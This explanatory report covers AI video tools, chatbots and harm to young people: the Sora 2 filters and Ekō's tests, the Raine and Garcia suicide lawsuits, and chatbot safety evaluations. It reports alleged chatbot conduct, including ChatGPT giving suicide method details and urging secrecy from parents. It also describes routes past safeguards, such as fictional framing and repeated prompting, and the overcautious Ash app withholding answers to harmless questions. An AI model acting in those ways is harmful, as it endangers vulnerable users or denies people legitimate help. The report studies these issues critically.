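In June 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups similar federal lawsuits, transferred Anderson's case to California to join a large set of cases about social media and young people. She objected that her claims were not about addiction, and that the California judge had already dismissed claims based on recommendation algorithms under Section 230. The panel replied that her complaint did describe the app as addictive, that the judge had let failure-to-warn claims continue, and that her case could return to Pennsylvania if it did not fit.

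Meta and other companies in the California litigation appealed rulings against them on Section 230, and the plaintiffs cross-appealed. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction on 10 August 2026, in an opinion by Nguyen (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). American courts usually allow one appeal, after a final judgment, as EPIC explains. Thousands of lawsuits can now proceed, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has not said whether it agrees with the Third Circuit about recommendations.

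Claims that platforms failed to remove videos are harder to win than claims that they recommended them. In December 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against TikTok and other defendants because the alleged harm came from protected content moderation decisions, according to King & Spalding, TikTok's law firm. MediaPost's *Google, TikTok Battle 'Vigilante' Parents Over 'Choking Challenge'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google and TikTok were opposing an appeal by parents who accuse them of leaving choking videos online.

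The Alexa incident would be hard to classify under the Third Circuit's distinction between searching and recommending. The reply resembles a search result because the girl asked for a challenge, but she did not ask for a dangerous one, and Amazon's software selected which challenge to read out.

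## AI-generated video: Sora 2 and videos made for children

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with a phone app called Sora. The app turned typed descriptions into short, realistic videos with sound. Users could post these to a scrolling feed, much like TikTok's, that recommended videos to others. The app was at first open only to invited users in the United States and Canada, but it reached a million downloads in five days, according to Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025).

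OpenAI limited the first version of Sora to adults (*Sora System Card*, 2024) but let teenagers use Sora 2 from the age of 13.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, describes one filter that checks the user's prompt and can block it, and another that checks the finished video, including its frames and speech, and can withhold it. OpenAI said that it applied both more strictly to users it believed were under 18. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI also promised a feed suitable for teenagers, default limits on how long they could scroll, and a visible watermark on every video.

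To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts written to get around its rules and ran them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos the filters caught and how many of the harmless ones they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
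| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |

About 49 in every 1,000 unsafe violent videos got through the filters, compared with three in every 1,000 unsafe videos about self-harm. But the filters also blocked 54 in every 1,000 harmless videos in the self-harm category. If some of those were about people who asked for help and recovered, the filters blocked a kind of story that may protect viewers.

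Users may also get past a filter that stops 95% of unsafe videos by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of success, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of producing at least one unsafe video. Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that fails once may fail every time, and a user who finds one that works can reuse it.

OpenAI's results include no figure for dangerous stunts, although its feed rules covered them. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists "dangerous challenges likely to be imitated by minors" among the content the company might remove. Film classifiers watch a whole film before judging such behaviour, whereas OpenAI relied on automated scanning, with staff reviewing users' reports and checking some of the feed. The rule applied only to sharing within the app, so it would not necessarily have stopped someone from making a stunt video,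 downloading it and posting it elsewhere.

### What Ekō and 404 Media found

In November 2025 Ekō, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, published an investigation of how these safeguards worked for teenagers. Its researchers opened four accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. Using simple prompts, they made 22 videos they considered harmful, including videos of teenagers taking drugs, children with guns in school corridors, and racist caricatures.

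Ekō's announcement also mentions videos "explicitly suggesting self-harm". The example Futurism describes is less explicit. It shows a girl taking drugs with a weapon beside her, which Ekō interpreted as suggesting a risk of self-harm. A 13-year-old's account should not have been able to make that video, but the video does not depict self-harm, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI's figure of 99.70%.

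The 22 videos don't give a failure rate either, because Ekō's announcement omits the number of failed attempts. If the filters missed 4.9% of unsafe videos, the researchers would have needed about 450 attempts to get 22. If the researchers made only 50 attempts, the failure rate was 44%. Ekō says it took "just a few clicks", which suggests the number was nearer 50 than 450. OpenAI had also promised stricter filters for teenagers, so even a rate of 4.9% would have been worse than its own results implied.

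The app also recommended antisemitic and racist caricatures and violent animations to the researchers' accounts within minutes of signup. Futurism reports that alarming videos, including gun battles and sexual assaults, appeared even for accounts that had made no videos. For imitation, the feed is probably a greater concern than the 22 videos because it can introduce a violent act to someone who wasn't looking for one, while a teenager who requests a violent scene already has the act in mind.

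Videos from Sora 2 also spread to other platforms. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* found accounts on X and TikTok devoted to strangulation videos. One account on X had posted dozens since mid-October 2025, most about ten seconds long and showing a teenage girl as the victim. Once someone downloads a video, OpenAI's filters and feed rules can no longer limit who sees it.

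These findings show that Sora 2 could produce the videos and that people could come across them, but not that anyone imitated the acts in them. The "teenagers" in Ekō's test were researchers, and 404 Media covered what accounts had posted but not what viewers did afterwards.

Some organisations objected to the app because of the content available on it. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, demanded in November 2025 that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, accusing the company of rushing it out without adequate safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated the app an "Unacceptable Risk". These objections did not require proof of imitation, because a company can have good reason to keep sexual violence out of a 13-year-old's feed even if no viewer would ever copy it.

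### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, so the closure does not show that it accepted its critics' arguments. The app and website shut on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies build the model into their own software. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company was planning to bring Sora back.

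Closing one app has a limited effect when similar tools are available. *Close to the Edge*, a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, followed online communities that celebrate people who have committed mass violence. Their members had relied heavily on Sora to make videos. Graphika expected Sora's closure to reduce these videos only in the short term, and had already seen some members switch to other American and Chinese video generators. Like Ekō, Graphika described videos and the people posting them but did not measure whether any viewer became violent.

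### The "homeless man" prank

A prank that spread on TikTok in October 2025 is a clearer case of people copying one another. Pranksters used an AI image generator to add a homeless man to a photograph of the family's home, sent the picture to a parent or partner as if the man were there, and posted the frightened replies. Some recipients called the police.

Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that the prank demeaned homeless people and frightened those who received the pictures. They also said it was dangerous, because officers who believe there is an intruder will respond as they would to a real burglary. Police in Round Rock, Texas, reported two calls prompted by the prank, and police in Dorset, England, dealt with one from a worried parent.

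This was almost certainly imitation, since many people are unlikely to have independently thought of putting the same kind of stranger in the same kind of photograph within a few weeks. Pranksters copied how other pranksters used AI, which they had learned from ordinary posts by real people. They did not copy what the AI depicted, which was usually just a man standing or sitting in a room.

The case is therefore poor evidence that people will copy AI-generated stunts, but it shows a weakness in filters that check each picture or video separately. A picture of a man in a kitchen breaks no sensible rule, and it became dangerous only when someone sent it to a parent with a false message. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in its Sora 2 document, which says that some misuse depends on context and requires additional information to judge. An image generator could block requests to add strangers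 to photographs of homes, but that would also stop a family from adding a missing uncle to a Christmas picture. Telling parents about the prank and asking them to ring home before calling the police has fewer drawbacks.

### AI videos and small children

Teenagers chose to use Sora, but children too young to type a prompt can encounter AI videos in the feeds they watch. Critics call mass-produced, low-quality AI content made to attract views "AI slop". Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* found that slop made up 59% of the videos TikTok recommended to a new account, about three times the share on YouTube. The company, which sells video-editing software, also examined 10,742 videos in 20 categories. Children's content had the highest share of slop, at 57%, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*.

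The 57% figure describes the videos in a category, not what children watched. The 59% figure is a better measure of exposure, but it comes from a new account, which is unusual because TikTok has not yet tailored its recommendations to the owner. Neither figure gives the share of videos that were dangerous, because slop also includes harmless videos, such as a badly drawn AI cartoon about counting ducks.

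In August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) made a more alarming claim, which it attributed to a new study. The study was *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), an analysis published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. Pugnana and two colleagues at an Italian research centre on terrorism had monitored TikTok and found AI-generated cartoons in which cute fruit and vegetables torture or kill one another. Some cartoons imitated terrorist propaganda or drug cartel violence.

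Pugnana described the videos and the comments beneath them but did not measure children's behaviour or thinking. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* points out that the analysis had no sample of children, no control group and no cognitive tests. Pugnana was more cautious than the headline, writing only that the videos "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate". Euronews also described the videos as aimed at children, whereas Pugnana wrote that young people often watch them. Many of those viewers could be teenagers who enjoy the contrast between cute characters and gore, and who are much less likely than four-year-olds to misunderstand the joke.

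The study points out that bright colours and cartoon characters can make a violent video look innocent to moderation software and to a parent glancing at the screen. But it gives no total for the videos or the children who saw them, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

Gentle educational videos could be riskier than gory ones if they teach something false. In an invented example, a company uses AI to make a cheerful song video about crossing the road. The children in the video step out between parked cars, and a van passes harmlessly through one of them. An adult would recognize the mistake, but a three-year-old might learn that this is how to cross a road, especially since the video is presented as a lesson and a parent chose it for that reason.

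Such mistakes are plausible because video generators have had trouble with physics. OpenAI advertised Sora 2 as more physically accurate, which had been difficult for earlier models. A human animator would have to draw a van passing through a child on purpose. Someone who uses AI to make hundreds of short videos may not watch each one to the end, so children may see the mistake before anyone notices it.

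Some evidence suggests that children learn about danger from the screen. In a 1994 experiment, Richard Potts and colleagues showed six- to nine-year-olds television programmes with either a lot of physical risk-taking or very little. Children who had seen more risk-taking then said they would take greater risks in situations shown in pictures. A later experiment by Potts and Swisher found that a programme about safety made children less willing to take risks and better at spotting hazards. Both experiments measured what children said rather than how they behaved, but the results are still a reason to check educational videos more carefully than obvious nonsense.

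### Stunts without injuries

AI-generated videos can show stunts that nobody could perform. If a real video shows a boy jumping between two roofs, at least one person has made the jump, though the video may leave out ten failed attempts. A video generator can produce an impossible jump as easily as a possible one, and can show the character landing unhurt. Viewers who treat a video of an impossible jump as evidence that it can be done will misjudge whether the jump is possible at all, as well as the odds of success.

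The same freedom could make a video safer. An AI character can fall, be in pain and miss a summer of football without anyone getting hurt. Seeing the injury might discourage copying, as seeing a model punished did in Bandura's experiments. Too much detail about how the character got hurt would turn the warning into instructions, as happened with Alexa. People who make videos to attract views also have little reason to show the consequences of an injury.

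### Realism and labels

Children may respond more strongly to violence that they believe is real. In an experiment published in 1972, the psychologist Seymour Feshbach showed the same film of a riot to children aged nine to 11, but told some that it was news footage and others that a Hollywood studio had made it. Those who thought it was real were more aggressive in a laboratory game afterwards. A realistic AI video without a label might therefore have more influence than an obvious cartoon. But the game measured general aggression, so the experiment does not show that the children were copying the rioters.

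Children may also learn more easily from human characters than from talking vegetables. In a 2018 experiment by Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea, four- to six-year-olds gave away more stickers after hearing a story about a human character who learned to share, but not after hearing the same story with human-like animals. The experiment measured real behaviour, but it tested a kind act from a picture book. Cartoons are not necessarily harmless, since Bandura found that children copied those too.

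Realism may matter in another way to people who already admire an attacker. Some members of the communities Graphika studied said that AI videos of attackers in everyday situations made the attackers seem "real" and easier to feel close to, even though these members knew the scenes had never happened. Viewers can evidently identify with an attacker, which is one proposed cause of imitation, without believing that a video is genuine.

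OpenAI's videos carried a watermark showing viewers that they were artificial, and hidden data about their origin that software could read. A watermark might prevent imitation if viewers conclude that nobody has really done the stunt. It would not help a child too young to know what it means, and it does not show whether the stunt is dangerous. A person might copy a watermarked video because the act looks fun, just as children pretend to be superheroes without believing that anyone can fly.

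Research on labels has mostly concerned belief and persuasion:

- In a 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. They considered headlines less accurate when a label said that AI had written them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them.
- Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 1,600 Americans found AI-written arguments about public policy just as persuasive with a label as without one, although most of them believed the label.
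- Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many continued to rely on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake. Some did so although they believed the warning.

None of the three studies measured whether anyone copied an act. Together they suggest that a label can make people doubt a factual claim without removing the influence of what they have read or seen. If the same is true of stunts, a label would correct a viewer's belief that the jump really happened but would not remove the wish to try it. That is a guess based on judgements about headlines, policies and guilt, and people might respond differently to a physical act that could hurt them.

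### Volume and tailoring

Because AI video is cheap to make, more dangerous clips exist, but a child does not necessarily see more of them, because a child's viewing time is limited. Suppose a child watches 100 short videos a day and one in 1,000 shows a dangerous act. The child sees one such act about every ten days. If the platform doubles in size but the proportion stays the same, the child's exposure does not change. If the proportion rises to one in 200, the child sees a dangerous act about every two days. Kapwing's figures show that AI video has taken up a large share of the feed, but not that it has changed this proportion.

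Tailoring videos to the viewer could affect the risk of imitation more than the number of videos does. Sora's "cameo" feature let users record their face and voice to appear in generated videos, and let them share their likeness with friends. A teenager could therefore watch a convincing video of himself performing a stunt he had never tried. If identifying with the person on screen encourages imitation, seeing oneself should encourage it unusually strongly.

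One experiment measured something close to imitation of a personalised synthetic figure. In 2009 Jesse Fox and Jeremy Bailenson, then both at Stanford University, used virtual reality to show people a computer-generated figure running on a treadmill. People who saw a running figure with their own face reported more exercise over the next day than those who saw a stranger's figure running or their own figure standing around. They all knew that the figure was artificial. The study relied on participants' own accounts of their exercise, and its result may not extend to dangerous acts. Most people already think they ought to exercise, but they have stronger reasons not to copy a figure of themselves jumping off a roof.

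OpenAI applied extra filters to videos of real people, including one for graphic violence. A successful stunt is difficult for such a filter to catch because it contains no graphic violence.

Researchers could test labels and tailoring safely by using, as Bandura did, a harmless act that children would be unlikely to invent. They could randomly assign children to see either a stranger or a figure with the child's own face perform the act, with or without a label that an adult explains, and count how many copy it. Comparing only labelled and unlabelled videos would need about 900 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in copying from 20% to 15%.

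## Chatbots and self-harm: the Raine case and tests of models

A video is the same for everyone who watches it, but a chatbot writes its replies for one person and can keep doing so for months. Several families say that such conversations contributed to a relative's suicide. The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. (Anyone who finds this subject distressing can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

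### What the Raine family alleges

According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They allege that it remembered personal details, imitated human empathy, affirmed whatever he wrote and prolonged conversations, and that OpenAI knew these features could endanger vulnerable users. The family is suing for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, and wants damages and an order requiring better safeguards.

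The complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family later added an allegation that the company had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations.

Most of the allegations concern instruction and encouragement. ChatGPT allegedly answered Adam's questions about methods in detail over several months, including on the night he died. It also allegedly encouraged him by treating his suicidal thoughts as reasonable, presenting itself as the one who understood him best, discouraging him from letting his family find out, and offering to help with a suicide note. Depiction plays a smaller part, but the complaint says that ChatGPT discussed a celebrity's suicide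 with him and wrote about suicide in romantic terms.

Research on news and television therefore has little bearing on the main allegations. The alleged conduct is closer to one person urging another to die, which is a crime in California if done deliberately. Depiction matters more in a later suit by a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. The father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

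Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second figure does not distinguish replies that encouraged suicide from replies that gave the number of a suicide prevention line.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, which forbid using it for suicide or self-harm, and had repeatedly disguised his intentions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that he had obtained information from another AI service and a website. It added that Adam himself had said that people he reached out to ignored him.

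If Raine had already found the same information elsewhere, ChatGPT's alleged instructions may have made less difference. But that does not address the alleged encouragement, since a website that describes methods does not answer a teenager's messages or advise him to hide things from his parents. His earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out ChatGPT's influence either. According to Ladd Wheeler's account of imitation, the people most at risk are those who already want to act but are holding back, and safeguards exist largely to protect them.

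The 100 referrals are relevant, but their effect depends on what else the replies said. If both sides' counts are right, ChatGPT referred Adam to help about once for every two times he mentioned suicide. A helpline number at the end of a reply does not cancel instructions earlier in it, just as a warning in an article did not help the girl who heard only the excerpt Alexa read aloud.

OpenAI also says that Adam got past some warnings by saying his questions were about a fictional character. This may shift some of the blame to him, but it also implies that the safeguards relied on users to give honest reasons. Instructions are just as usable inside a story, so safeguards need to account for what a reply would teach as well as the user's stated reason for asking.

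PC Gamer reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to its argument that Adam had broken the terms of use. A company that expects teenagers to use its product can expect some of them to break its rules, though the terms may matter in a contract dispute.

### Where the case stands

The case has not produced a verdict. The Superior Court of California (2026) held a hearing on 30 January 2026 on whether to coordinate it with similar lawsuits. A judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers for the families told the court in July to expect 50 or more, and that the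 litigation could last for years.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service and that those rules therefore do not apply. According to the San Francisco Focal, the families reply that the defects lie in design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

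*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the law at issue in *Anderson v. TikTok*. This defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a video platform, because the law protects services only from liability for information that someone else provided. Someone other than TikTok made the choking video, whereas OpenAI's own model generated the replies to Adam. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's writing, but every human author does that too.

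Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### The Garcia case and role-play

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide that February. Character.AI's users talk to companion chatbots that play invented characters or ones based on celebrities and fiction. Garcia alleged that her son became attached to a character in a romantic and sexual role-play, withdrew from his family, and did not get help when he wrote about suicide.

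In the Raine case, OpenAI says fiction was a pretext for getting information. In the Garcia case, the company offered fiction as its product, and instruction played little part. Role-play makes it hard to separate depiction from encouragement, because the user is also a character in the story. A reader only watches when a novel's heroine begs her lover to follow her into death, but in a role-play the user is the lover and may take the plea personally. A filter that examines one line at a time might classify the exchange as ordinary romance.

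In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

### OpenAI's estimate of users at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people.

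The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, because many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, 2025) reports that 20% of American high school students said in a 2023 survey that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Even if each of them did so in only one week of the year, an average of about 0.4% of students would do so in any given week. OpenAI's figure is lower, but this does not show that ChatGPT protects people, because the figure covers all ages and more serious signs, and misses everyone who did not write about their thoughts.

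Deaths among users don't prove harm, for a similar reason. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the world average of about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 would die each week even if the chatbot influenced nobody. Some of them would have written to it about suicide, and their families would later find the messages. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how many similar people who don't use a chatbot die by suicide.

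The figure also depends on how accurately OpenAI can detect such messages. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the total. Even so, if ChatGPT responded badly to only one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, 1,200 people a week would get a bad response at a dangerous time. That is a strong reason to test the replies, whatever brought those people to the chatbot.

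### Tests of older models

Most early tests used short scripts. A study led by Wojciech Pichowicz, published in August 2025, sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 for mental health care and five for general use. The researchers rated none adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. A marginal chatbot did not intervene properly but probably did not increase the risk. One chatbot responded to a statement of suicidal intent as if it showed admirable determination, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).

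Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. A wrong number could delay urgent help, but it is much easier to correct than a failure to recognise danger. The scores combine these different faults, so they do not show that half of the chatbots encouraged suicide.

Campbell instead tested questions about a suicidal friend, because teenagers sometimes present their own troubles as a friend's. In March 2023, ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google Bard each received five scripted messages, and two trained school counsellors assessed the replies. All three chatbots suggested a suicide hotline, but only Bing gave the number 988, and none explained that there were better options than self-harm.

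In a second round in the summer of 2024, the replies were generally more detailed and featured 988 more prominently. ChatGPT's answers grew from 500 words to 2,198, partly because the researchers had added two questions. Google's shrank from 606 words to 461 despite the extra questions, though a distressed teenager may prefer the shorter answer. The test is useful evidence that models were improving, but a model that gives good advice about a friend may still reply badly to someone who writes that they want to die.

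The RAND Corporation tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers found a need for "further refinement" in all three. They published their results on the day the Raines sued. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these tests.

### Newer models, single replies

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash, an app built for mental health support, with six general-purpose models from 2025. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. One test used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with and without an innocent-sounding reason for asking. The table gives the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that the researchers rated harmful.

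| Model | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than the older GPT-5. Adding an innocent-sounding reason to a prompt had little effect on some models but a large effect on others. However, Stamatis and colleagues tested the general-purpose models through the developer interface, which may lack protections that companies add to their own apps. The same models also scored close to 100% on two other safety tests, one of which used several messages to try to extract information about methods. A model's score therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

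Ash had a low rate of harmful replies, but it also rarely gave direct answers to harmless questions. In RAND's set of 30 questions, it directly answered only about 5% of those with very low risk, while the three GPT models answered all of them. A model can avoid harmful replies by not answering questions directly, but it may then also withhold facts that would help a worried parent.

In October 2026, *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues) tested a newer Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with seven mostly small or older models. Each model wrote one reply to each of 3,247 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Another AI model then checked the replies for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed, giving false information or agreeing uncritically.

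Eight models replied to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models. The most common fault was inattention to what the person had written. Adding labels that identified the suicidal themes in a post did not help, and four of the eight models did significantly worse. Llama 3.1's share of faulty replies, for instance, rose from 56% to 72%.

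Models did much better with instructions, written with clinicians, to acknowledge the person's distress, ask about immediate safety and help them reach support. With both the labels and these instructions, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. This suggests that much of the problem is a lack of guidance on how to respond, even when a model recognises the danger. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the instructions closely matched the scoring checklist, and an AI judge may miss what a suicidal person would notice. The test also ended after the model's first reply, so a good reply could still have led to a bad conversation.

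None of these tests included the most capable models that companies were selling in December 2026.

### Longer and real conversations

The Raine complaint describes thousands of chats over several months, which a test of one reply cannot reproduce. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and later said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

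*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied seven-turn conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public. Forty-three people, including 40 qualified mental health professionals, played fictional clients in July 2025. Each message disclosed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The clinicians scored 829 replies during the conversations.

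The model nearly always expressed empathy and advised the user to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the user to keep talking in 14%. For messages about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Judd and colleagues consider this withdrawal a risk because a person who has just disclosed something painful may feel rejected. They also cite clinical research finding that asking people about suicide does not make them suicidal and may help.

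The Raine complaint alleges nearly the opposite fault, that ChatGPT kept a suicidal boy talking. A chatbot could avoid both faults by continuing to discuss someone's distress while encouraging them to contact other people and refusing to help with a plan. It is unclear whether OLMo withdrew because of the conversation's length or the number of disclosures, since both increased together. Seven turns are also too few to show what happens after weeks of daily use.

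Real conversations are better evidence of how people write. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 sessions from the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. An AI judge flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate safety filter had caught 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in 77 of these Ash had offered crisis resources anyway. The three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

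The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the filter missed, the rate was nearly 4%. To look for cases that the AI judge had missed, clinicians also read a random sample of 600 sessions. They found six with a risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The paper concludes that failures probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all sessions, but only 1% of the sample involved a risk. With six cases, a true failure rate of 40% among people at risk would still produce no failures about one time in 20.

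The audit also measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether they used them or were safer afterwards. People who choose a mental health app may write about suicide differently from a teenager who opened ChatGPT to do homework.

### Evidence that chatbots help

One of Ash's three failures shows how hard it is to measure harm. The chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, but the researchers counted the session as a failure because the chatbot did not offer crisis resources. The user wrote in feedback that the urge had passed and that the chatbot had helped a great deal. Both judgements can be right, since the reply may have helped that day but left the user without a number to call the next time.

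Other users have reported similar benefits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't know how many of them would have recovered anyway. It also could not include anyone who had died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they only cover cases where someone alleges harm.

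The evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety is stronger. Scienceline cites a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI* in which a chatbot reduced both. The chatbot was purpose-built, staff monitored its messages, and the comparison group was on a waiting list. The results are a good reason to keep developing such tools, but they do not show that an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot prevents suicides. Chatbots may help many people a little and harm a few severely, and neither the trials nor the lawsuits show whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

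### News coverage of chatbot-linked deaths

Reports of these deaths could prompt imitation. Researchers do not appear to have measured this, and older evidence gives no clear answer. Suicides rise by 13% on average after coverage of a celebrity's suicide, but the 2020 meta-analysis found no clear rise after suicide reporting in general. The teenagers were unknown when they died, but each new court filing brings their deaths back into the news. Young readers who also confide in a chatbot may identify with them. A small effect would probably not show up in death records.

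The lawsuits also give journalists an unusual amount of private detail. The Raine complaint, which anyone can read online, quotes months of messages and describes methods. A journalist who follows the World Health Organization's 2023 guide would leave out the methods and the final messages, which resemble a suicide note. The guide predates these lawsuits, and no guidance for chatbot-linked deaths appears to be in wide use. Such guidance should also tell journalists not to explain how a user got past a chatbot's safeguards, because that is also a form of instruction.

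The rule against reducing a suicide to one cause is especially easy to break here, because plaintiffs in a lawsuit have to argue that the defendant caused the harm. The headline of the Tech Justice Law Project's press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) includes the allegation that ChatGPT "coached" Adam to suicide. Lawyers for a family may reasonably write that way, but Campbell, in a scientific journal, states as fact that conversations with AI have "induced" adolescents to die. A suicidal reader who uses a chatbot could conclude from this that such conversations inevitably lead to death.

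Two reports on the Lebanese case from 1 December 2026 show that reporting practice varies. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* gives the 988 number before the story, as the guide recommends. The San Francisco Focal describes the boy's last video, a detail that adds little to understanding the lawsuit.

As with the suicides at France Télécom, the public has an interest in knowing whether a company contributed to these deaths. A journalist can report that a chatbot allegedly gave a boy information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, without quoting the messages. Judges and juries need the full messages but can read them without making them public. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI filed the complete transcripts under seal. Sealing them protects vulnerable readers and the family's privacy, but it also prevents outside researchers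 from checking either side's account.

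## Mass shootings: news coverage and attackers who used chatbots

Researchers have asked whether news coverage of one mass shooting leads to another, as they have with suicides. The subjects overlap because many mass shooters are also suicidal, according to Mother Jones, an American magazine. But mass shootings are much rarer than suicides, so any effect is harder to measure. In a country with 26 mass shootings a year, a 10% increase would mean fewer than three extra attacks, while chance alone can move the annual total by ten in either direction.

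### Do attacks come in clusters?

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a contagion model to American records of school shootings and mass killings, which they defined as incidents with four or more people killed. In the model, each attack raises the chance of another for a while, and the extra risk fades exponentially. A simplified version is:

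λ(t) = μ + Σ (n/τ) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

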